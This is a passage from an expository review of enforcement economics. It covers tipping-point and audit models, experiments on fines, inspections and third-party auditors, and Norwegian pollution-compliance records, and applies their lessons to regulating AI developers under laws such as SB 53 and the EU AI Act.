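Enforcers find few violations by themselves. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite data from an association of fraud examiners in which tips accounted for 42% of initial detections and law enforcement agencies for 2%. Their model explains how people can stop giving such tips.

Each person or company in the model works with a randomly chosen partner and sees how the partner behaves. Partners who behave differently hinder each other, and violations also harm other people, so a law-abiding partner gains by reporting a violation. A partner who is also breaking the law doesn't report it, because an investigation would probably expose them both. A violation is therefore more likely to be detected when more of the others comply.

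A simplified example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the authorities catch 10% of violators unaided, and law-abiding companies report all the other violators they work with. If 10% of companies violate, each violator has a 91% chance of getting caught. If 80% violate, the chance is 28%. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, violating is profitable once the chance falls below 50%, which happens when more than about 56% of companies violate. The authorities' staff and budget are the same above and below this threshold.

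In the full model, universal compliance is always an equilibrium, because a lone violator's partner is certain to report. If the fine is below a certain level, there are also equilibria in which many people violate. A fine above that level removes these equilibria, since some people would obey the law anyway and their reports make violating too risky for the rest. A smaller increase in the fine reduces the number of violators, but those who remain commit worse violations. The mildest violators have dropped out, so the others expect more extreme partners and adjust to them.

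Acemoglu and Jackson's main result is that if a government suddenly introduces a law that demands much more than people are used to, the whole first generation breaks it, and some violation persists permanently. Older people, whom the law exempts, could report the younger ones, but they don't, because they would then have to work with partners who had been forced down to a standard far from their own. If the government moves to the same law in small steps, each generation complies with the standard in force when it starts out, and everyone eventually complies with the full law. The proof covers cases in which the authorities detect few violations on their own and people care a great deal about matching their partners.

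Acemoglu and Jackson use duelling in France as an example in their 2014 working paper of the same title. Louis XIII banned duelling in 1626, and he and Louis XIV executed some officers who took part. Historians still report about 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign, with more than 4,000 deaths. The authorities saw few of these duels and had to rely on reports from participants and bystanders, whose class regarded duelling as normal.

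California's SB 53 looks fairly safe by this reasoning, because it holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves and so starts close to existing practice. A law that suddenly required far more than any developer now does would get less help from insiders. Acemoglu and Jackson expect private enforcement to achieve least where violators mainly deal with other violators, so reporting would be weakest for chip smuggling.

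A widely ignored rule can also weaken enforcement of another. In an extension of the model, an excessively strict law on one kind of behaviour makes so many people violators that hardly anyone is left to report more serious offences. If nearly every developer had an inadequate training summary, each would have a reason not to report a rival's missing safeguards to the AI Office. This applies less to employees, because an engineer who reports a skipped safety test has usually broken no law and has less to fear from an investigation than a rival company does.

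*When is Trust Robust?* (2024) models disapproval instead of reporting. Some people, whom the paper calls scoundrels, cheat whenever they can. The others cheat only if the gain outweighs their own guilt and other people's disapproval. Observers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they disapprove of a cheater in proportion to the probability that the cheater is a scoundrel. If scoundrels are a share q of the population and a share s of everyone else cheats, that probability is q/(q + (1 − q)s).

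When only scoundrels cheat, anyone who cheats must be a scoundrel. Disapproval of cheating fades as ordinary people join in, fastest when scoundrels are rare. If scoundrels make up 20% of the population, disapproval halves once 25% of the others cheat. If they make up 5%, it halves once about 5% of the others cheat. With enough scoundrels, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody else cheats. With fewer, there is also an equilibrium with widespread cheating, and a tipping point between the two. As scoundrels become rarer, smaller disturbances can upset the good equilibrium and the bad one becomes harder to leave.

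A rule that almost everyone obeys may therefore be more fragile than one with a few known violators. If a developer known for recklessness releases an AI system without the required tests, other developers can still see this as disreputable, but the stigma may largely disappear if a respected developer does the same. The theoretical model has no inspectors or fines, though, and a penalty that did not depend on reputation would limit the damage. Tolerating some scoundrels, which the model suggests may be worthwhile, also makes little sense for rules where a single violation could be catastrophic.

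Tipping points also appear in models where people move into and out of crime. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* derives a low-crime and a high-crime equilibrium from these movements. In its model, the number of active criminals responds more to the rate at which people give up crime than to the rate of imprisonment.

### Violations that come back in a different form

In the models so far, a firm that pays a penalty either complies afterwards or repeats the same violation. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), the firm can redesign the violation, so the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch. A chip smuggler might do this by registering a new shell company after the authorities blacklist the old one.

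Jin and colleagues found three possible equilibria when penalties are limited. The firm may comply fully, cause harm until the regulator detects it and then stop, or keep redesigning its violation. All three can occur in a simple example with invented figures. Suppose a violation earns the firm €2 million a month until the regulator detects it, the fine is €5 million and a redesign costs €3 million. Redesigning pays if the new version is likely to earn more than €8 million before the regulator detects it.

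| Monthly chance of detection | Average life of a violation | Earnings per version | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | €20 million | Redesigns every time |
| 20% | 5 months | €10 million | Redesigns every time |
| 30% | 3.3 months | €6.7 million | Violates once, then stops |
| 50% | 2 months | €4 million | Complies from the start |

Increasing monitoring from 10% to 20% doubles the cases the regulator has to handle, but the firm still violates the rules every month, so the harm is the same. Better monitoring reduces the harm only above 25%. Jin and colleagues conclude that a partial investment in AI monitoring can create congestion instead of deterrence. An agency in this position would look increasingly successful if it measured itself by the violations it detected.

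Firms can also use AI to cut the cost of a redesign. If that cost falls from €3 million to €1 million in the example, the threshold rises from 25% to 33%, and a regulator that had just reached 30% would again face new versions. Higher fines for repeat violations would counter this. At a 20% chance of detection, the firm would stop after its first fine if it expected the second to be €10 million. But the regulator would have to recognise that the new version came from the same firm, and the law would have to allow the higher fine.

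Human review can become the bottleneck when AI does the monitoring. Suppose a system flags 200 cases, 20 of them real violations, and the staff can review 50. If they choose at random, they will find five violations on average. A more sensitive system might flag 600 cases, 30 of them real. The staff can still review only 50, so they will now find two or three on average. Jin and colleagues therefore put as much weight on the false alarm rate as on detection intensity.

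### Missed audits and empty records

Firms also draw conclusions from an enforcer's inactivity. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector can carry out audits. A constrained inspector rarely completes an audit, while a functioning one can make an audit more likely by trying harder, though some attempts still fail. The firm sees only whether an audit took place, not how hard the inspector tried.

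In Lukyanov's numerical example, a firm gains from violating the rules in any single period if the chance of an audit is below 22%. A functioning inspector who tries hard carries out an audit in 80% of periods, and a constrained one in 2%. If the firm considers both types equally likely, it puts the chance of an audit at 41% and complies. After a period without an audit, the firm becomes 83% sure that its inspector is constrained, because such a period is much more likely with a constrained inspector (98%) than with a functioning one (20%). Its estimate of the chance of an audit falls to 15%, so it now gains from violating. After a second period without an audit, the estimate falls to 5%.

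The inspector may have been functioning all along but had bad luck. It expects violations and tries as hard as it can, but the firm keeps violating the rules because it does not believe an audit will happen. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. A completed audit can end the trap even if it finds nothing. In the example, one audit at the start would have raised the firm's estimate from 41% to 78%.

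These figures are for a firm that looks only one period ahead. In the model, detection ends the relationship, as when a company loses its licence. A firm that cares about the future therefore has more to lose and may keep complying much longer. If the firm values the next period at 90% of the present one, Lukyanov's proof guarantees the trap only after 575 missed audits in a row. The trap may begin much earlier, but the model cannot predict when. The model also fits AI laws imperfectly, since a developer that pays a fine normally stays in business.

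The AI Office resembles Lukyanov's inspector because nobody yet knows how many cases its staff can handle. If it published only its fines, companies could not tell an inspection that found nothing from one that never took place. Publishing every completed inspection would show that the office can carry out inspections.

A steady minimum of inspections also helps. Lukyanov proved that raising the constrained inspector's audit rate and lowering the functioning inspector's, while keeping the average the same, slows the loss of deterrence. In the example, changing the rates from 2% and 80% to 12% and 70% keeps the average at 41%, but after one missed audit the firm estimates a 27% chance of an audit instead of 15%, so it still complies.

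In the trap, Lukyanov's functioning inspector keeps trying as hard as it can, because it learns nothing about the firm's conduct from a missed audit. But a completed audit that finds nothing is evidence that the firm is complying, which can give the inspector a reason to try less. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of violations the inspections would uncover. Suppose a government thinks it equally likely that 5% or 40% of companies are violating a rule. It inspects ten companies and finds nothing. If its inspections uncover 90% of violations, it can be 98% sure that the lower figure is right. If they uncover only 10%, it can be just 59% sure, up from 50% before the inspections. An agency that confuses these two cases will cut its inspections when they are least informative. Lukyanov describes earlier work by Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou in which an absence of findings makes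 a monitor look ineffective and fraud escalates. In one version, it eventually stops being worthwhile for the monitor to invest in detection.

Enforcers can also give up because they find too many violations. *Noncompliance and the Limits of Coercion* (Huckfeldt 1989) models a government that devotes more resources to enforcement as violations rise, but only up to a saturation point. Beyond that point, further violations make the government retreat, as many governments did over marijuana. The saturation point is lower in democracies and for laws that are not central to a government's survival. Huckfeldt concluded that short, aggressive crackdowns are unlikely to control violations of unpopular laws and tend to make a system more vulnerable to mass violation. This contradicts Kleiman's advice to start with overwhelming force, mainly because Kleiman's enforcer can keep up its effort until people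 adjust, whereas Huckfeldt's may lose political support first.

### Weak standards, strictly enforced

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak safety rule can leave AI less safe than no rule. The rule is weak because the required level of safety is low. They assume strict penalties for non-compliance, and nobody in their model breaks the rule, so the result is not an argument against partial enforcement.

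In the model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the system for hospitals, then invests further, and the two share the revenue. A simplified example with safety alone shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each point of safety brings in €1 million, which they split equally, and contributing x points costs (x²/100) million euros. Without regulation, each contributes 25 points, for a total of 50.

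Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 safety points. The developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 40. This gives the developer €20 million, more than the €18.75 million it made before. The specialist still makes €4 million, so it stays in the market. Everyone complies, but safety falls from 50 points to 40.

Laufer and colleagues proved that such a backfire can happen in a broad class of cases, but only if the required level is no higher than the market would have reached anyway. It does not happen when the rule applies to the general-purpose developer alone. In the example, requiring 40 points from the developer would raise the total to 65, because the specialist would still add 25. Suitable requirements for both companies can increase the profits of each, since each can invest without worrying that the other will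 rely on its efforts.

If enforcement were weak and the specialist could ignore the 40-point rule without penalty, it would add only 25 points to an unsafe system. The developer could no longer count on the specialist to make up the difference and would go back to contributing 25 itself. A violation rate of zero is therefore little evidence of safety if the standard is too low or applies to the wrong company.

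### Telling the models apart

A low violation rate is compatible with both kinds of model, so it is less informative than how the agency, the firms and potential informants respond when violations rise.

| What to look at | Signs that violations will fall back | Signs that violations will spread |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened when violations rise | They rise too | They stay flat or fall |
| Reports from rivals, partners and staff | They keep pace with violations | They become rarer as violations spread |
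| Firms that have paid a penalty | They comply afterwards | They return with a modified violation |
| Inspections in quiet years | They continue, and firms can see that they do | They stop, or firms cannot tell |
| Violations after a temporary crackdown | They return to their earlier rate | They stay low if the crackdown was large enough |

The last row lists a lasting improvement as a warning sign because it means the system has more than one equilibrium, so a large enough disturbance could push violations back up just as permanently. Where there is only one equilibrium, the effects of both crackdowns and lapses wear off.

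Large differences between otherwise similar groups can also point to a tipping point. Acemoglu and Jackson cite estimates that Greeks evaded 30% of their taxes in 2011 and the British 7%. Different norms may explain part of this gap, but Greece also had a much larger shadow economy, which makes evasion easier regardless of norms.

There are too few frontier developers to estimate a tipping point from their violation rate. Caseloads, reports of violations and repeat violations could give an earlier warning if the agency records them separately. For example, reports could fall because fewer companies are breaking the rules or because fewer people are willing to report violations. Unannounced inspections of a few randomly chosen companies would help the agency tell which.

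## Experiments on inspection, fines and audits

The models in the last two sections assume that people weigh the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, and some also assume that inspectors make a similar calculation. Experimenters have tested these assumptions on students in laboratories, and on parents, factories, taxpayers and people on probation. None of the subjects were AI developers, and only two of the field experiments, both in India, studied companies. The results are most useful for showing which parts of an enforcement policy people respond to, and how long the response lasts.

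### Watching past violators more closely

Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme, in which an agency watches past violators more closely, on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student chose 61 times between complying with a rule at a fixed cost and violating it. Students in the lightly watched group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. Anyone caught violating the rule moved to the closely watched group, where the chance of inspection was 50% and the fine was 300. A student in that group who passed an inspection had a 10% chance of returning to the lightly watched group in some runs and a 90% chance in others. Each run had a 10% chance of ending after every period, which gave students a limited reason to care about the future.

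In the lightly watched group, most students violated the rule when the model predicted they would. In the watched group they were less predictable:

| Compliance cost | Violation rate with a 10% chance of getting out | Violation rate with a 90% chance of getting out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% (predicted: 0%) | 18% (predicted: 0%) |
| 200 | 49% (predicted: 100%) | 37% (predicted: 0%) |
| 375 | 81% (predicted: 100%) | 64% (predicted: 100%) |

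The middle row is the test of enforcement leverage, because complying cost 200 and the expected fine was only 150. The model predicted that a better chance of getting out would move everyone from violating to complying. The better chance lowered the violation rate by 12 percentage points, or by 18 points in the last three of the seven runs, when students had more experience. In the bottom row it lowered the rate by 17 points, although the model predicted no effect.

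Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes would reduce their payoff more. The probability of choosing a strategy with expected payoff U is proportional to exp(U/μ), where μ measures how erratic people are. For a watched student with a compliance cost of 100 and a 10% chance of leaving the watched group, the expected payoff is about 3,125 for complying only while watched, 3,000 for always complying and 2,500 for never complying. With μ at 976, the value that best fits all the data, the model predicts that 22% of such students will violate, which matches the observed rate. Its predictions were never off by more than 14 percentage points. Adding risk aversion, the obvious alternative explanation, did not improve the model.

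An agency that followed Harrington's cheapest policy exactly would therefore get less compliance than it expected. The policy gives watched firms barely enough reason to comply, and people who make such mistakes would then comply about half the time. The agency needs to give firms a stronger incentive, through a larger fine or a better chance of leaving the watched group.

A company with a compliance department probably makes fewer mistakes than a student playing for about $13. The students also improved with practice, as μ fell from 1,144 in the first four runs to 747 in the last three. But AI developers and regulators have had little practice with the new rules.

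### Heavier penalties when inspectors can respond

In that experiment, a computer program carried out inspections with fixed probabilities. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) used human inspectors to test the paradox of penalties, the prediction that a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives the details. Both papers report 196 subjects and the same design, so it is safer to count them as one test.

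The subjects first earned money in a quiz at a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of them could then steal from each other over 30 rounds. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who could spend 5 points to check one person and earned 10 for catching a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the light penalty and others with the heavy one.

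The formulas for the inspection game predict a theft rate of 5/10, or 50%, under both penalties. The inspection rate should fall from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%). The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds, across both orders:

| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Thefts, observed | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspections, predicted | 83% | 20% |
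| Inspections, observed | 48–64% | 31–56% |

Inspectors did cut back when the penalty rose, but much less than predicted, and thefts fell by around 20 percentage points. The heavier penalty worked because neither side was as calculating as the theory assumes. Even at the lowest inspection rate in the table, 31%, a thief facing the heavy penalty could expect to lose about 8 points to gain 5, yet a third to a half of people still stole. Inspectors also checked more often than they would have if they had foreseen how thieves would react. Rauhut and Junker reproduced the pattern in simulations when about half of each decision was random. Rauhut also found that people learned only slowly from what the other side did.

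Large companies that employ former regulators should be better at predicting an agency's behaviour than the Leipzig subjects were at predicting each other's, so the paradox may be stronger among AI developers. Even in Leipzig, fewer inspections offset part of the gain from a heavier penalty, and an agency would have to guard against that.

The theory's matching prediction is that paying inspectors more for each violation they find will reduce violations and leave inspections unchanged. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) tested this on 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, contrary to the theory. Few government inspectors earn a bonus for each case, so real agencies would need another way to reward them.

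### Thorough and cursory inspections

In these experiments, every inspection uncovered every violation, but *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025) let inspectors choose between a thorough inspection and a cheap one that often missed violations. Companies could also break the rule in a way designed to get past the inspector. The 164 subjects played in nine sessions in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

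Inspectors chose the cheap, cursory inspection in over 60% of rounds. It had no immediate effect on compliance. A thorough inspection raised compliance immediately, but the effect disappeared within about three rounds. Being fined did not noticeably change what a player did next, though players with a longer history of fines complied somewhat more. The best predictor of a player's compliance was whether they were already complying.

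Overall, players complied far more than the theory predicts for people indifferent to risk. Baris and colleagues attribute this to habit. Habit would help explain how a rule can survive weak enforcement for a time, but it would also make a high violation rate hard to reduce.

Baris and colleagues conclude that an agency with limited capacity gains more from improving the quality of its inspections than from increasing their number or raising fines. The result on quality is plausible, but inspectors chose whom to inspect thoroughly, so thorough inspections were not randomly assigned. If inspectors concentrated on players they suspected, the comparison could understate or overstate the effect. The result on fines comes from people who had just paid one. A larger fine could still deter people who have never been fined, as it did in Leipzig.

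*Deterrence Effects of Fine and Non-Fine Penalties* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on environmental violations in Indonesia. Fines deterred more than other kinds of penalty, but the presence of inspections and penalties mattered more than their size. This is consistent with the Purdue experiment, in which students reacted to incentives without calculating them exactly.

The experiment shows that the effect of one inspection fades, but it does not show how soon an AI regulator would have to return, because three laboratory rounds cannot be converted into months. For a company, a round might be the time between inspections, the time between model releases or a financial year.

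### A fine that made parents later

Penalties can also make behaviour worse, as *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found in an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents came after the 4 p.m. closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children, and the parents paid nothing extra. The researchers counted late arrivals each week for 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter at the time charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

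Before the fine, each of the six centres had about eight late arrivals a week. Over the 12 weeks with the fine, the average was about 16. The centres then withdrew the fine, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. Late arrivals had risen from roughly 5% to 11% of all collections. At the four centres that never had a fine, late arrivals fell slightly, from ten a week to eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations and could not choose between them:

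- **The fine gave parents information.** Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel a child. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still knew this after the fine had gone.
- **The fine turned a favour into a service.** Parents who had felt guilty about using a teacher's free time could now pay for it. This explains the initial rise well, but explaining why lateness stayed high when the price went back to zero takes an extra assumption, namely that people continue to treat something as a commodity once it has had a price.
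- **Lateness made further lateness easier.** If a teacher already has to stay for one child, a second late parent causes little extra trouble. The centres may have moved from an equilibrium with few late parents to one with many, past a tipping point like those in the previous section.

The day-care study tested a small fine with certain detection, since teachers noticed every late parent. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Some later evidence also suggests that the effect is not general. In online surveys that described the same situation, respondents said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, but the original study was also small, covering ten day-care centres in one city.

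The first explanation applies most easily to companies, because they have no guilt to lose, though their employees do. Nobody yet knows how large an ordinary fine under the EU's AI Act will be. If the AI Office's first fine for a missing training summary were €100,000, every other developer would learn that the risk was smaller than it had feared. Withdrawing the fine or promising tougher ones later might not restore the earlier uncertainty.

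### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Many regulators leave inspection to private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and traditionally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years on 473 factories, most of them textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

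The old system produced little useful information. A factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. In what they called backchecks, the researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the readings at the same places. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the audit readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract the least attention.

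For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineers recheck 20% of readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the fee to accuracy, paying the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Across all pollutants, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit under the old system was about 29 percentage points higher than the share the engineers found. Under the new system the gap was about 5 points, a fall of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

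The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. An agency that looked only at the violation rate would have missed most of the benefit. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

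Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants declined during the first year and then jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which hints that the bonus had a separate effect. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when another of their clients under that system had recently had a backcheck. The changes probably depend on each other. Central payment would do little good if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and without backchecks, auditors could collect a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

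The audits could also lead to serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories lost water or electricity at least once for violations. More honest reports might achieve nothing where the regulator rarely acts on them. With that caveat, this experiment bears more directly on AI rules than the others here, because its subjects were companies with real stakes. An AI developer that chooses and pays the outside experts who test its models creates the same conflict of interest.

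### Doubling the number of inspections

Alongside the audit reform, the same regulator doubled its inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, in an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to go, and compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that most extra visits went to plants that did not need them. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on suspected offenders. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

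That threefold difference comes from a statistical model fitted to the experiment, not from a trial that compared the two methods directly. It also understates what good targeting could achieve, because the regulator had poor information about pollution. With better monitoring, the regulator would have known where to send inspectors.

Some random inspections are still justified despite this result. They do little to reduce pollution, but they are a good way to measure it, because targeted visits reveal only what happens at suspected plants. Gujarat's regulator had about 20,000 plants to watch, whereas an AI regulator could visit every frontier developer every year. The AI regulator would be more likely to choose targets within each company, such as which models or safety tests to inspect. With poor information, it could still spend most of its time on the wrong ones.

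### Income that someone else reports

In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority, and taxpayers report the rest themselves. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used this difference to distinguish honesty from lack of opportunity to cheat. The tax authority selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the others. The following year it sent letters to randomly selected taxpayers in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

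Taxpayers concealed almost none of the income that a third party had reported, but a substantial share of the income they had to report themselves, so the same person could declare a full salary and hide income from a side business. Taxpayers who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year, and so did those who received a warning letter. Neither measure affected declarations of third-party-reported income, because taxpayers already declared almost all of it.

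The figures cover only evasion the auditors could detect, so the true gap may be wider. The researchers followed taxpayers for just one year after the audits, which is too short to show whether the effect faded as it did in the experiment by Baris and colleagues.

For companies, the main lesson is that an independent record can improve compliance more than a higher chance of audit. Under California's SB 53, a developer's report of a safety incident resembles self-reported income, since the developer often has the only evidence. A cloud provider's record of how much computing power a customer used is closer to an employer's salary statement. But while an employer has little reason to help an employee cheat, a cloud provider that owns part of a developer might have a reason to help that developer. A developer that trains its models in its own data centres may have no independent party to report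 on it.

### Swift and certain punishment on probation

The main test of concentrated enforcement, the policy of making punishment certain for a few people before extending it to others, took place in Hawaii. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE. People on ordinary probation could repeatedly fail drug tests and miss appointments without consequence, until a judge lost patience and sent them to prison for years. Alm told HOPE participants in open court that every violation would bring a short stay in jail within days. They also had to take frequent random drug tests. The programme started with a few dozen people and grew to more than 1,500.

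*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reports a randomised trial of 493 people that compared HOPE with ordinary probation. Over one year, police arrested 21% of HOPE participants for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. HOPE participants failed 13% of their drug tests, against 46%, and missed 9% of their appointments, against 23%. An independent test was important because these effects are very large for a probation programme, and more so because Kleiman was the theory's main advocate.

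The US Department of Justice paid for a field experiment on the HOPE probation programme, with about 1,500 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, found no significant overall difference in arrests between people in the programme and those on ordinary probation. Over nearly two years, police arrested 40% of the people in the programme and 44% of those on ordinary probation. Courts revoked probation at similar rates in both groups.

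Alm objected that the four counties had not really reproduced the programme, but the evaluators judged that the counties had carried it out well on the whole. Even if Alm were right, a policy that works only under its inventor would be of limited use. The trial is strong evidence that courts cannot rely on swift, certain and mild punishment to reduce crime wherever they adopt it.

The trial by Lattimore and colleagues is weaker evidence against the tipping-point models. These predict that people will commit fewer of the violations that the enforcer punishes, which here were failed drug tests and missed appointments. The trial's main outcomes were arrests and revocations, and the models do not predict whether people who use fewer drugs also commit fewer crimes. The models also assume that many violators compete for an enforcer's limited attention. Testing this would require comparing whole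 counties that concentrated enforcement with counties that spread it out. The trial compared individuals within the same county, so it can show whether stricter treatment changes a person's behaviour but not whether the group has a tipping point.

The results in Hawaii may also have owed much to how lax ordinary probation was there. In a county whose probation officers already respond to most violations, a promise of certain punishment changes less. Companies would probably show the same pattern, with the largest gains where punishment has so far been uncertain.

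Few other features of HOPE carry over to companies. Many participants were dependent on drugs, so some could not easily stop even when they wanted to, whereas companies can usually comply if they are willing to pay for it. But a regulator has no equivalent of three days in jail starting the day after a violation. An investigation and a fine can take years, and a developer may have released several new models by the time it pays.

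### What moved behaviour, and for how long

| What changed | Effect | How long the researchers saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough inspection (Baris and colleagues) | Compliance rose | About three rounds |
| Twice as many inspections, with the extra ones at random (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) | Compliance rose slightly | During the experiment |
| An audit, or a warning of one (Kleven and colleagues) | Taxpayers declared more self-reported income | The following tax year |
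| A penalty four times as heavy (Rauhut and Junker) | Thefts fell by around 20 points | 15 rounds |
| A small new fine (Gneezy and Rustichini) | Lateness doubled | At least four weeks after the fine ended |
| Independent auditors, with backchecks and pay for accuracy (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) | False reports fell by 80%, and pollution fell | Two years of audits, with lower pollution six months later |

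Better information had the most consistent effect. Independent auditors in Gujarat and third-party reports in Denmark both made violations harder to hide, and in laboratory experiments thorough inspections worked but cursory ones did not. Where inspectors went and what they could find mattered more than the number of inspections.

The evidence on fines mostly fits Becker's condition, although it looks contradictory. In Leipzig, the heavier penalty raised the expected loss from theft above the gain, and thefts fell. In Haifa, many parents probably valued half an hour at more than the 10-shekel fine, so the fine gave them little reason to be punctual and may have removed a better one. A fine too small to deter may therefore be worse than an unspecified threat, at least until people discover that the threat is empty.

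The durations of the effects are harder to compare. A thorough inspection is a single event, and people can forget it. The Gujarat audit reform was a standing arrangement, so factories had reason to respond for as long as they expected honest reports to continue. Its effects might have faded just as quickly if the factories had gone back to choosing and paying their own auditors, but the researchers did not follow them long enough to find out.

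## Compliance records from environmental regulation

Pollution regulators have kept records for decades, while the experiments in the previous section followed people and factories for a few years at most. Regulators typically inspect a factory about once a year or less and fine only a few of the violators they find. They also measure the resulting pollution, such as waste in a river or dust in the air. Few other fields have such a long record of both partial enforcement and its results.

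### Do firms comply more than they need to?

Harrington developed his model to explain why American factories in the late 1970s and early 1980s seemed to comply more than Becker's condition predicts. Economists named this the Harrington paradox, and several treated it as an established fact.

Nyborg and Telle showed in *A dissolving paradox* (2004) that the evidence for the claim was thin. Two later papers supported it by citing a book that Harrington had used and a survey that only cited Harrington. The book contained evidence of widespread violations. Economists also had little reliable data on what compliance cost, and without that data nobody can say that a penalty was too low to explain compliance.

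Nyborg and Telle then studied Norwegian records from 1992 to 2002, which covered inspections of 794 firms with pollution permits and yearly self-reports from 304. Norway seemed to have the same paradox. Its Pollution Control Authority inspected the self-reporting firms once every 27 months on average and considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections, yet it rarely found severe violations that persisted.

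Counting minor and serious violations separately mostly resolves the puzzle. Between 1997 and 2002, inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections but a major one in only 12%. They mainly checked maintenance and internal routines, so a firm could be in violation without exceeding its emission limit. The authority usually responded with a warning letter and a deadline, and a firm that documented a repair in time normally faced no further action. A firm that ignored the letter risked fines, the loss of its permit or prosecution. The authority filed only 5 to 17 formal accusations a year from 1998 to 2001, but nearly every accused firm received a criminal penalty. One plant paid more than €500,000 for releasing mercury into a fjord.

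Rare prosecutions and quick repairs are not a paradox, because both can result from firms minimising their costs. Suppose a repair costs €100,000. A firm risks no fine before it gets a warning, so it has no reason to hurry. After the warning, the authority knows about the fault and will check. If ignoring the warning brings a 60% chance of a €250,000 fine, the expected penalty is €150,000, so the firm makes the repair. If every firm faced these incentives, inspectors would find faults almost everywhere, but few faults would last and hardly any cases would reach court.

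Such a two-tier regime can also be stable. The share of Norwegian inspections that found a violation stayed between 77% and 84% for six years. More minor violations lead to more letters but no more prosecutions, so they don't use up the capacity that makes the threat of prosecution credible. The regime could fail if many firms ignored their warnings at once. Nyborg and Telle mention a companion paper in which they showed that, if prosecution is costly, an economy can have one equilibrium with very high compliance and another with very low compliance. Under certain conditions, warnings make a shift from high to low compliance less likely.

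The Norwegian data fit Becker's condition but do not really test it, which is their main weakness. Nyborg and Telle did not compare firms under stricter and laxer policies, so something other than the threat of prosecution could have kept serious violations down. Of the firms whose self-reports showed serious violations, 13% had them again in their next report, close to the 14% among all self-reports. The warnings may have worked, but the figures would look the same if serious violations were accidents that struck firms at random. The journal version, Nyborg and Telle's *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), is more cautious than the working paper. It calls the pattern "less paradoxical" and treats unexpectedly high compliance as a hypothesis that still needs evidence.

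### One fine, many mills

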